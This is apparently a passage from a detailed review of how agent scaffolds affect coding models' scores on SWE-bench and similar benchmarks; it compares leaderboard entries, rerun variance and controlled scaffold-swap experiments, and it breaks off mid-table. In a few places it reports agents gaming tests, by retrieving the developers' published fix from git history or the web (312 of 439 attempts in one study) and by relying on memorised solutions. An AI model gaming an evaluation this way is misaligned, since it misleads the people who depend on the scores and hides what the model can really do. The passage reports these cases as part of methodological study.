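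SWE-agent's lead over mini-SWE-agent grew from 4.1 points with Sonnet 4 to 7.6 with the newer Sonnet 4.5, which doesn't fit a smooth trend. Different people ran the tests for the two rows, which may explain some of the increase. But Wizwand also lists leads of 2.4 to 4.4 points for SWE-agent with three strong open models, MiniMax-M2.1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, mini-SWE-agent was half a point ahead. So a model's release date alone doesn't determine how much it gains from SWE-agent.

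Scores for the same model and scaffold also differ from table to table. Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent has 77.8% here, 76.8% in the survey by Guo and colleagues, and 76.2% in Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (Score)* from April 2026. Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists 76.4% in its archived SWE-bench table. The 1.6-point spread is larger than OpenHands's lead with Opus 4.5 in either source that lists both scaffolds. The gap is wider for MiniMax-M2.1 in mini-SWE-agent, which has 70.4% in Wizwand's table and 74.8% in Vals AI's, the same score that Wizwand lists for the model in SWE-agent.

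The order of two models can change from one set of runs to another. In early 2026, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that Opus 4.5 was about a point ahead of the newer Opus 4.6 on the official leaderboard. In Vals AI's runs with the same scaffold, Opus 4.6 leads by 1.8 points. A difference of a point or two between scaffolds therefore means very little unless someone has repeated the runs.

These results weaken the case for elaborate scaffolds more than they support capping. As models improved, the effect of a richer scaffold on SWE-bench Verified scores fell from clearly positive to about zero, but capping requires a negative effect. A developer could reasonably replace OpenHands with mini-SWE-agent for Opus 4.5 to save maintenance work, but shouldn't expect a higher score.

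### Entries where the minimal scaffold is ahead

In the Vals AI SWE-bench table, last updated on September 1, 2026, 84 of the 88 entries use mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 5 is first with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. A richer scaffold could add at most 3 or 4 points to these scores, and the table has no entries that show whether it would.

Three comparisons with commercial scaffolds use slightly older models. Claude Code and Codex each ran with a model from their own developer, while Factory's scaffold ran with another company's model.

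| Model | Scaffold | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 | 6 min 50 s |

The 2.8-point difference for Opus 4.8 is 14 tasks, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 scored 6.2 points higher with mini-SWE-agent than with Codex, a difference of 31 tasks, which is harder to dismiss. That is slightly more than the 6-point gap between the best and worst of the ten reruns that Liu and Han cite, and two runs picked at random would usually be closer together. Factory's score is almost the same as Codex's, so a bad Codex run probably doesn't explain the difference, although a lucky mini-SWE-agent run might.

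This is the best leaderboard evidence that a minimal scaffold can beat a vendor's own product by more than noise, but it doesn't show that anything in Codex restricted the model. GPT-5.5 took about a quarter of the time and cost about half as much per task with Codex as with mini-SWE-agent. Codex may include instructions to work quickly, which would be an effect of the scaffold. Or the two runs may have used different settings for how long the model reasons, in which case mini-SWE-agent's design had little to do with its higher score. Factory took almost as long as mini-SWE-agent and still scored 6.4 points lower, so time can't fully explain the lower scores of both products.

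mini-SWE-agent's lead came almost entirely from the easier tasks. GPT-5.5 resolved 92% of the tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes in mini-SWE-agent and 86% in Codex. For tasks that take up to an hour, it resolved 81% in mini-SWE-agent and 74% in Codex. It resolved 50% of the 42 tasks that take one to four hours in both scaffolds. If Codex mainly prevented GPT-5.5 from using its full ability on hard problems, we would expect a gap on these tasks too. A tendency to stop before the last check would fit these results better, but confirming this would require the run records.

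A vendor's scaffold may also use more than one model. In December 2025, the operators of SWE-rebench, another leaderboard for coding agents, suggested that Claude Code's rank relative to plain Opus 4.5 might reflect its use of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 for some actions. If so, part of the gap comes from the difference in models, and removing the scaffold's tools or planning steps wouldn't close that part.

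In the same table, Mistral-Medium-3.5 scored 66.4% in Vals AI's mini-SWE-agent runs, where it had only a shell. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, it lost 23 points when it had only a shell. Since the model can repair code well through bash alone, most of that loss probably came from something else in Fan and colleagues' shell-only version, such as the instructions it gave the model or the way a run could end before the model had edited anything.

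### DeepSWE and the vendors' scaffolds

Some people cite DeepSWE, a newer benchmark from the company Datacurve, as evidence that mini-SWE-agent beats the vendors' own scaffolds. DeepSWE would be a good test of this claim. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, it has 113 long tasks from 91 active open-source projects in five programming languages. Its developers wrote the tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the projects, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. For each task, they also wrote a program that checks how the software behaves, regardless of how the model solved the task.

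But the current leaderboard can't support the claim, because every entry uses mini-SWE-agent. Entries differ in the model and the reasoning effort the tester requested, and none uses Claude Code or Codex. A high score shows that a model can do long tasks in a minimal scaffold, but it doesn't show how the model would have done in another one.

DeepSWE would still suit such a comparison better than a single pass through SWE-bench Verified, because each configuration attempts the whole set four times and the published data include a confidence interval for the variation between runs. Runs that exceed the model's context window count as failures. This rule could put mini-SWE-agent at a disadvantage once someone adds scaffolds that trim their history.

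### A multi-agent scaffold that scored higher

The clearest result in the other direction comes from icat-agent, which repairs code with several cooperating agents. Chen, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* that it resolved 67.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks with GPT-5.4 at the "xhigh" reasoning setting. With the same model and setting, they report that mini-SWE-agent resolved 59.1%, which was the benchmark's best result at the time. The difference of 8.3 points is about 61 of the 731 tasks.

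A run starts with a model checking whether the issue text names the faulty file, names the faulty function, describes the expected repair, and gives enough information to reproduce the bug. If it does all four, repair starts immediately. Otherwise, an Explorer agent first searches the codebase for likely locations and related code. The developers found that 41.2% of SWE-bench Pro issues name neither the faulty file nor the function. They accept some unnecessary searching because they think it is better than starting a repair in the wrong place.

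Two agents then work in parallel. The Patch Editor changes the code, while the Validator writes tests that reproduce the bug and runs them against each candidate patch. The Patch Editor receives the pass or fail results and the statements that may have caused a failure, but not the tests themselves. The Validator can run the patch but has no access to the Patch Editor's reasoning. They continue until a patch resolves the issue or the budget runs out.

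The separation is meant to prevent two mistakes that a single agent can easily make. If the agent first writes a weak test based on the one example in the issue, it may then write a patch that handles only that example. If it writes the patch first, it may write a test that only confirms what the patch does. Chen and colleagues show both mistakes in runs of SWE-agent. In one run, the patch removed an optimisation from a database query, and the test checked the text of the new query instead of the results it returned.

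By the definition used here, icat-agent is partly rigid, because its code assigns the roles and, by design, hides information from the agent that writes the patch. Yet a strong model scored higher in it than in a scaffold that hides nothing, which counts against any general rule that stronger models do better with fewer restrictions. The kind of information a scaffold hides may matter more than the amount, since the Patch Editor can still run code and revise its work after a failed test, which the repair stage in Agentless couldn't do.

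Hiding the tests may not have caused the gain, because the Explorer, the parallel work and the repeated feedback changed at the same time, and two agents can make more model calls than one. If the 59.1% came from the leaderboard rather than a new run, differences in setup may also account for part of the gap. Two useful controls would be running mini-SWE-agent with the same budget per task and, separately, letting the Patch Editor read the tests.

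With GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro, icat-agent also beat Claude Code by 6.3 points and cost $1.49 per task against $2.67. This implies that Claude Code scored about 61%, only 2 points above mini-SWE-agent, so of the two multi-agent products, only the newer icat-agent shows much advantage over mini-SWE-agent. Across models and rival scaffolds, icat-agent's gains were 6.3 to 18.5 points on SWE-bench Pro and 3.6 to 8.4 on Verified. The developers chose the design and ran the tests themselves, so independent runs would make these numbers more convincing.

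### Five scaffolds or five attempts

Scaffolds with similar scores may still solve different tasks. Researchers sometimes measure this by counting the tasks that at least one of several scaffolds solves. Suppose five scaffolds with the same model solve 184 tasks between them, while the best one alone solves 147. This difference does not by itself show that the best scaffold prevented the model from solving the other 37.

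That conclusion doesn't follow, because five runs of a single scaffold would also solve more tasks between them than one run does. Take an invented model that always solves 110 tasks, solves another 74 half the time, and never solves the rest:

| Kind of task | Number | Solved in an average run | Solved at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Solved half the time | 74 | 37 | 71.7 |
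| Total | 184 | 147 | 181.7 |

A task with a 50% chance of being solved in each run has a 1 in 32 chance of going unsolved in all five, so five runs together solve almost all of the 74 tasks. The combined total is about 182 using the same scaffold in every run. A total of 184 from five different scaffolds would then provide almost no information about the scaffolds.

Real runs do vary this much in small tests. On the *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard, which uses 50 of the 500 tasks, two runs of one agent with Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and 68%. A fair comparison would count the tasks solved at least once by five scaffolds with one run each, then subtract the number solved at least once in five runs of the best scaffold. Only a surplus would point to a real difference between scaffolds. DeepSWE's data already include the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts, which would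 provide the second total for mini-SWE-agent.

A combined total also overstates what anyone could achieve in practice, because someone has to pick the right patch without seeing the hidden tests. Agentless sometimes submitted a wrong patch even though it had generated a working one.

When scaffolds do differ in performance, the cause can be small. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent studies the records of another agent's runs and rewrites its scaffold. On SWE-bench, agents often saved their changes with a `git` commit before submitting. The scaffold collected only uncommitted changes, so it submitted an empty patch. A reminder to check the patch before finishing raised one agent's pass rate by over 2%. The model had already done the repair, so the gain came from submitting finished work, not from more freedom to search or edit.

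### Limits of the leaderboard record

Developers choose which results to submit to the main leaderboard, so they can try several settings, enter the best, and leave out disappointing results. The SWE-bench team marks the runs it performed or checked. The mini-SWE-agent entries all come from one fixed configuration. The 10- to 14-point leads of early 2025 therefore partly reflect a comparison of rivals' best results with an untuned baseline, and the true advantage was probably somewhat smaller.

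Contamination may have made the convergence look stronger than it is. The benchmark's repairs are public, and a model that has memorized one from training needs little help finding the faulty file. Hu and colleagues suggest that even without exact memories, models may depend less on the scaffold because they have had so much practice with this kind of task. Their ProgramBench results support this. The two strongest models scored 7 to 9 points higher in OpenCode and Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, so elaborate scaffolds still help strong models on some kinds of work.

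A shell also gives an agent a way to cheat. If the test environment contains the project's later history, the agent can look up the developers' fix with a single `git` command. Epoch AI deletes that history and blocks network access in its SWE-bench Verified runs. Testers who don't take these precautions could overstate the score of any scaffold with an open shell, while a fixed pipeline that never lets the model run commands wouldn't get the same boost.

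Some SWE-bench tasks are faulty. Epoch AI's review of the benchmark estimated an error rate of 5 to 10% and now rates it "Flawed". OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article on the news site The Decoder, describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, and frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

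The audit implies that about 82 tasks, more than 16% of the benchmark, have faulty tests. Yet Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in Vals AI's runs, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. A test that rejects some correct solutions may still accept the one the model writes, but a model that remembers the developers' solution is much more likely to write one that passes. When scores are this high, a difference of a few points between two scaffolds may depend on which one leads the model to the wording or structure the tests require, even if both scaffolds produce working repairs.

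Changes to the test setup can also look like progress in the models. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together, and scores rose significantly when it retested key models. The new scaffold has a shell and two standard editing tools, and it shows the model its remaining token budget after each turn. The older setup evidently understated what those models could do, but because all three parts changed at once, the improvement can't be credited to the scaffold alone.

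## Experiments that swap the whole scaffold under a fixed model

In a swap experiment, one team runs the same model on the same tasks in two or more complete scaffolds and compares the scores. This removes most of the differences in team, date and settings found between leaderboard entries. Because the whole scaffold changes at once, the comparison shows how much the choice of scaffold matters but can't isolate the effect of a single tool or rule.

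Web access can change the task that a scaffold experiment is meant to hold fixed. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had it, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the developers' published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. Those attempts passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for attempts that never used the network. A scaffold with a better web tool would have seemed better at repairing code. Liu and Han discarded these runs and cut off the agents' network access.

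### Why each scaffold needs a second run

A model's output is partly random, so the same model in the same scaffold solves a slightly different set of tasks on each run. Even with the temperature set to zero, the standard deviation was more than 1.5 points in the rerun experiment that Liu and Han cite. With a standard deviation of 1.5, two runs of an identical setup differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. A tester who ran two scaffolds once each could easily mistake such a gap for an effect of the scaffold.

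Liu and Han therefore compared each difference between scaffolds with the difference between two runs of one scaffold. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated the runs in all three scaffolds for five of the models. They split SWE-bench Verified into a hard set of 45 tasks, which annotators expected to take a person more than an hour, and a larger set of 447 others. (They left out eight tasks whose tests need a public web service.)

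The repeat runs prevented at least two false conclusions. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved 26 of the hard tasks and OpenCode 21 in the first run, but all three scaffolds solved 24 in the second. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds were nearly tied in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent fell 3.4 points behind OpenCode, and the gap was statistically significant even after correction for the number of comparisons. Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

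### Three scaffolds with similar scores

The first table gives the number of hard tasks solved in each run, out of 45. Technical faults reduced the total from 45 to 43 or 44 tasks in two of the Qwen3.8-27B runs.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 19, 20 | 17, 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 21, 23 | 19 |
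| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

Each scaffold comes first with two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tie on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scaffolds' average scores over all seven models differ by at most 1.5 points, and chance could explain all of these differences.

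Four of the models also ran on the larger set, where 445 tasks could count towards the score:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 78.2% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.9%, 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |

Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points on average here, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every model call, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. By this measure, they are the most and least elaborate of the three scaffolds.

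The average combines small differences in both directions. Claude Code trailed mini-SWE-agent by 1.8 and 1.4 points with the two Qwen models, and led by 1.6 points with DeepSeek and 2.0 with Opus 5.5. The more elaborate scaffold did relatively better with the two stronger models, which is the opposite of what the capping claim predicts, but this pattern may be due to chance (p = 0.06). Claude Code also connects to other companies' models through a compatibility layer, which could have lowered its scores slightly with Qwen, although it used such a layer with DeepSeek too.

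Claude Opus 5.5, the most relevant model for the claim, scored nearly the same in all three scaffolds. On the larger set, 373 of the 391 tasks that all three scaffolds completed had the same outcome in each. But Opus 5.5 solved 358 of those tasks in all three, which left little room for a difference. The hard set had a similar ceiling. In the first round of runs, eight of its 45 tasks were not solved by any combination of model and scaffold, which left 37, and Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38. These results show that none of the three scaffolds badly hurts Opus 5.5 on familiar repair tasks, but not whether one would hold it back on work it finds difficult.

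Differences between scaffolds were similarly small when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash worked on tasks other than code repair. On 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks, the data rule out a difference of more than 2 points between any two scaffolds. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code ranked first in one run and last in the next.

### Which tasks change, and how many it takes to notice

Two scaffolds could have equal scores and still solve different tasks. Liu and Han checked this by counting flips, which are tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. On the hard set, rerunning the same setup flipped a median of 13% of tasks, as did swapping the scaffold. Changing the model flipped 26%. On the larger set, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rerunning flipped 6 to 8% of tasks and swapping the scaffold flipped 7 to 8%.

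The flips also didn't repeat consistently. If one scaffold were reliably better at certain tasks, it should solve the same ones again in the second run. With the two Qwen models on the hard set, there were 12 cases in which only one of two scaffolds solved a task in each run. It was the same scaffold both times in five cases and a different one in seven. The agents also edited nearly the same files after a swap as after a rerun, so different tools evidently didn't lead the model to a different part of the code.

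Differences are hard to detect when few tasks flip, because a paired test can use only the tasks on which two runs disagree. The hard set usually has about six. If all six favour the same scaffold, the result is significant at the usual 5% level, because chance would produce such a one-sided split only once in 32 times. Five out of five isn't enough, because chance would produce that split once in 16 times.

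At that rate of disagreement, a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, and no difference, however large, would be detected as often as 80% of the time. With 445 tasks, a difference of about 5 points would be detected 80% of the time. If a scaffold restriction lowered a strong model's score by 3 points, a single swap on the larger set would therefore usually miss it. Most of the losses with strong models in the component experiments were about that size.

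Smaller studies have the same problem. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three scaffolds with two models and found differences of up to 8 points between scaffolds running the same model. Only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero. According to Liu and Han, the study used 50 tasks and ran each combination once. Its measurements of token use are more informative, since tokens per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40.

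### Pairings in which the scaffold matters

An average over models can mislead, as OpenCode's results show. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, largely because it caps the length of replies. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs (90% interval 7 to 23). Liu and Han don't identify the cause of that lead. Luck probably exaggerates it, since it is the largest of 21 differences on the hard set. On the larger set, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by less than 2 points with the same model.

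The result closest to the capping claim comes from a side experiment that turned off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's extended reasoning, or "thinking". Each scaffold ran the hard set twice with thinking and twice without:

| Scaffold | Score without thinking | Score with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 20.0% | 31.1% |
| Claude Code | 25.6% | 23.3% |
| OpenCode | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Claude Code scored 5.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent without thinking, but 7.8 points lower with it. If thinking makes the model stronger, the claim predicts this reversal. A tester who used only Claude Code would have concluded that thinking did not help this model.

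The evidence is weak, though. Only mini-SWE-agent's change was significant (p = 0.04), and it was one of many comparisons. OpenCode also ran without its usual search program in this test. In Claude Code, HY4-Preview solved 23 tasks with thinking on and 18 with it off. That difference could also be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that Claude Code generally cancels the benefit of thinking.

Swapping the scaffold affects cost more consistently than score, but the effect on cost also depends on which model and scaffold are paired. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent took about the same number of steps, so Claude Code's longer prompt and fuller history made it more expensive. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in score. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps and Claude Code 104. Although mini-SWE-agent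 had the shortest prompt, it used the most tokens because its history grew with every extra step.

### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

To study this question, Hu and colleagues took five Qwen and five DeepSeek models, ranked the models within each family by a published coding index, and ran all ten in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They used random samples of 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 70 from ProgramBench, along with all 54 tasks from GitTaskBench, in which an agent has to use existing code to complete a practical job.

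On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead shrank steadily as the Qwen models got stronger, from 6.0 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with Qwen3.7-Max. The DeepSeek models showed no steady trend. OpenCode helped DeepSeek-R1 very little, helped the mid-range models more, and led by only 0.6 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a model must be capable enough to use a complex scaffold, and that a still more capable model no longer needs one. The step counts partly fit this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 18 steps in mini-SWE-agent but only 9 in OpenCode, where it seems to have stopped early. DeepSeek-V3 instead took more steps in OpenCode, averaging 36 compared with 16 in mini-SWE-agent.

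These trends are less certain than they look, because Hu and colleagues report no reruns or confidence intervals. The Qwen lead shrank from 18 of 300 tasks to 8. If runs disagree as often as they did in Liu and Han's experiment, 300 tasks are enough to reliably detect a lead of about 6 points, the size of the largest Qwen lead. A change in the lead is harder to detect than a single lead, because both leads being compared have random error. The steady decline across five models makes chance a less likely explanation, but the DeepSeek results don't show the same pattern.

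The other two benchmarks showed the opposite pattern. On ProgramBench, the weaker models did no better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, and only the latest ones, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, benefited consistently. On GitTaskBench, the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1. OpenCode, the richer scaffold, therefore helped the stronger models more, which is the reverse of what the capping claim predicts.

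Hu and colleagues offer a plausible reason. In failed mini-SWE-agent runs on ProgramBench, the agent often tried out the original program too much or too little. When rewriting `jq`, a tool for processing JSON, the agent ran the original 133 times and passed 24.7% of the tests. In Hu and colleagues' own richer scaffold, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68.2%. When rewriting a calendar program, the agent in mini-SWE-agent ran the original only three times before it started writing. In the richer scaffold, it ran the original 45 times and scored higher. These are two selected cases, but they show how a scaffold could help a capable model without restricting it, by guiding how it divides its effort.

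The GitTaskBench result calls for more caution because Liu and Han calculate that, at the rate of disagreement they observed, fewer than 55 tasks can't reliably reveal a difference of any size. The ProgramBench result has better support, since the 7- to 9-point gains for the two strongest models were measured across all 200 tasks.

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 work tasks, such as updating records and preparing reports, and gave partial credit for each finished part. Models with higher average scores tended to vary less from one scaffold to another. The rank correlation between average score and variation was −0.76, where −1 would mean that every higher-scoring model varied less than every lower-scoring one.

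Part of that correlation comes from the method, because the average and the variation are calculated from the same seven scores. If a model fails badly in one scaffold, its average falls and its variation rises. Qwen3.8-27B is the extreme case, scoring from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. Each of the other nine models varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points. Without Qwen, the correlation is −0.67, just short of statistical significance for nine models.

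Yao and colleagues traced part of Qwen's low score in Goose to calls to unavailable tools. In the runs they inspected, Qwen made 69 such calls, 68 of them attempts to read a file. Other models read the same files through Goose's shell, so the problem was mostly Qwen's failure to adapt.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, and that score varied little across scaffolds, but the share of tasks on which it earned full credit ranged from 23.0% to 32.1% depending on the scaffold. For GLM-5.3, that share ranged from 22.3% to 35.8%. Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and scaffold only once, and chance alone would produce a fairly large gap between the best and worst of seven scaffolds.

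Their test on held-out tasks is better evidence that the pairing of model and scaffold matters. They used some of the tasks to choose the best scaffold for each model, then compared those choices on the remaining tasks with a single scaffold for all models. Choosing separately raised the share of full-credit results by 2.5 to 2.7 points but changed average scores by less than 0.2 points. Matching the scaffold to the model therefore seems to have a real but modest effect on how often tasks are fully completed.

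The scaffold matters far more for very small models. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) describe their own scaffold for models that run on a laptop. It checks the agent's files and prevents the model from finishing if the checks fail. A Gemma model with about two billion parameters scored 0.821 out of 1 in this scaffold and 0.271 in the best of three others. In those three, 53 of the model's 54 runs ended within two minutes, although each had at least 90 minutes. In a separate test on new tasks, turning off five of the six finishing checks lowered the score by 0.152.

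Wang and Huang tested their own product on tasks they had designed, so the 0.55-point lead may overstate its advantage. Their test of the finishing checks is more convincing because it compares versions of the same scaffold. It shows that a forced check can help models that stop too soon, but Wang and Huang do not establish how the benefit changes as models grow.

### Few of these swaps include fixed steps

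Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent differ greatly in size, but all three give the model a shell and let it choose the order of its actions, unlike Agentless, which follows fixed steps. Similar scores in these scaffolds therefore don't show whether fixed steps limit strong models. The experiments do test the weaker idea that long instructions and extra tools are enough to hold a strong model back, and they give it little support.

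Some swaps did reveal that a scaffold was restricting the model. In *Harness-Bench*, a small scaffold called Nanobot sometimes replaced a tool's output with a notice that it had compressed the history, before the model had seen the output. Yao and colleagues found this in 38 of the 237 DeepSeek-V4-Flash runs they inspected. In one of those runs, the model kept rereading small pieces of source code and made its first change only at its 46th request. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 60.9 in Nanobot and between 64.8 and 68.3 in the other scaffolds. Nanobot was also the worst scaffold for GPT-5.6 Sol, which made about 38 requests per task there and 9 to 15 in the others. The same fault might explain both results, but Yao and colleagues report how often it occurred only for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

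A much larger restriction did little harm in Liu and Han's experiment. They removed the shell from Claude Code, so Claude Opus 5 could still read and edit files but couldn't run any code. It solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 36, 35 and 35 in three normal runs, although a test with only 45 tasks could have missed a moderate loss. The median amount of reasoning per task nearly doubled, so the model may have reasoned through what it would otherwise have tested. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, strong models scored about 20 points lower on simulated office tasks when they had no shell. A strong model can often fix a bug without running the program, but it can't finish an office task if its tools don't cover a necessary action.

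*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares an ordinary ReAct loop with two more structured scaffolds that do fix the order of work. (Jason Starace, an independent researcher, is not the first author of *PaperBench*.) GAIA is a benchmark of general questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In one of the structured scaffolds, the model writes a plan without access to tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out. In the other, a planner divides up the task, an actor does each part, and a rater decides whether the work is finished.

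Before collecting data, Starace registered a prediction that stronger models would vary less between scaffolds. Five models attempted 139 questions three times each, and the prediction failed. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 points between scaffolds, more than the weaker Sonnet 4.6's (22 points), and both models did better in the structured scaffolds than in the ReAct loop. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points. The differences between models in their response to the scaffold were statistically significant.

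Opus scored much higher with a fixed order of work, which appears to contradict the claim that rigid scaffolds cap strong models. But the structured scaffolds also had web search and a text editor, while the ReAct loop had a web browser. On questions that depend on finding facts online, that difference alone might account for much of the gap. Extended reasoning was also off for every model, which may have made a separate planning stage more useful than usual.

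The size of the gap also depends on how Starace treats runs that failed because of a software fault. The fault mainly affected the structured scaffolds with Anthropic's models. Counting the failed runs as wrong answers reduces Opus's gap from 28 points to 14. Leaving them out is fairer to the scaffolds, but the remaining runs may be easier than the excluded ones.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gives a clearer example of a fixed process losing information. Gringras tested six frontier models on safety benchmarks in four configurations, producing 62,808 results. Scores fell by 7.3 points in a configuration that split each question into parts and sent them to separate model calls. The splitting step had almost always dropped the list of multiple-choice answers, so the models were answering without seeing their options. A better model in the same pipeline would still have had to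 guess the options. A version that kept the list recovered 40 to 89% of the loss.

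## Restriction or unfamiliarity: models trained for a particular scaffold

A pipeline that drops the answer options hurts any model, because a model can't choose from a list it isn't given. Many other low scores might reflect unfamiliarity rather than restriction, with the scaffold providing everything the model needs but through tools and formats the model wasn't trained to use.

A single low score isn't enough to tell whether the scaffold restricts the model or the model just isn't used to it. If the scaffold is restrictive, the builder has to loosen it, but if the model is only unfamiliar with it, renaming the tools or giving the model some practice may be enough.

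### Habits from recorded runs

Developers train coding agents largely on trajectories. *SERA* (2026), a paper on training such agents, defines a trajectory as the sequence of reasoning, actions and observations from one complete run. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects successful trajectories, usually from a stronger model, and trains the new model to produce the same next action at each point. The new model learns how to repair code, but it also learns the tool names, call layout and usual order of actions from the scaffold used to record the trajectories.

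*DeNovoSWE* (2026) shows how specific these lessons can be. Its developers trained models to write whole repositories, using about 11,000 trajectories and one scaffold, OpenHands. They told the training software to ignore replies with failed tool calls, which is sensible, and also replies that used heredocs. A heredoc is shell syntax that passes several lines of text to a command, and agents often use it to write files:

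```
cat > check.py <<'EOF'
import requests
print(requests.__version__)
EOF
```

The models therefore got no direct practice at this in that stage of training. The lack of practice hardly matters in OpenHands, which has a separate editing tool, but in a scaffold with only a shell, a heredoc is one of the main ways to create a file.

Practice with the editing tool matters too. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) removed file-editing actions from some of its training runs, and the resulting model resolved far fewer tasks on an easy subset of SWE-bench.

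Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily remove such habits, and *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) explains why. As long as the tool list stays the same, a model that reads each tool's description and a model that just picks the name it knows make the same calls and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour reading the descriptions. The difference appears only when someone renames a tool or adds a similar one. In the paper's function-calling tests, changes of this kind cut a trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25%. The models had 3 and 4 billion parameters, so frontier models may cope better.

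In examples from *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), a model trained with supervised fine-tuning tended to keep calling a tool by its old name after it was renamed, while a model trained with reinforcement learning sometimes switched to the new name. The 30B Nemotron called file tools it didn't have, which looks like the same habit.

Developers can easily miss all this because they often test a model in the scaffold they trained it in. *SWE-OPD* (2026), for instance, uses the same code to build prompts for training and evaluation.

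### Practice in a bare shell

The same kind of training can make a minimal scaffold look better than its design warrants. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) lists six scaffolds in which the Qwen team recorded trajectories: mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent, OpenHands, Claude Code, Qwen Code and Terminus. For a model with this training, mini-SWE-agent isn't a neutral test. Other developers have an obvious reason to train on mini-SWE-agent too, since the SWE-bench team uses it to rank models.

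When a newer model does as well in mini-SWE-agent as in OpenHands, it may no longer need the more elaborate scaffold, or it may have been trained more with the simpler one. Leaderboard scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

The Qwen team also found that training on more trajectories from one scaffold steadily raised scores in that scaffold but helped much less in others. Training in SWE-agent transferred moderately well to OpenHands, but training in OpenHands transferred poorly to SWE-agent.

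### Fine-tuned models in other scaffolds

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, give the most detailed figures. They built software that connects a command-line scaffold to a model it wasn't made for by translating the messages between them. They then used SWE-bench Verified to compare four fine-tuned models of about 30 billion parameters, along with the two general Qwen models they were built from. SWE-Lego and Nebius were trained on OpenHands trajectories, while SERA-32B and Nex-N1 came from other training pipelines.

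| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (starting model) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
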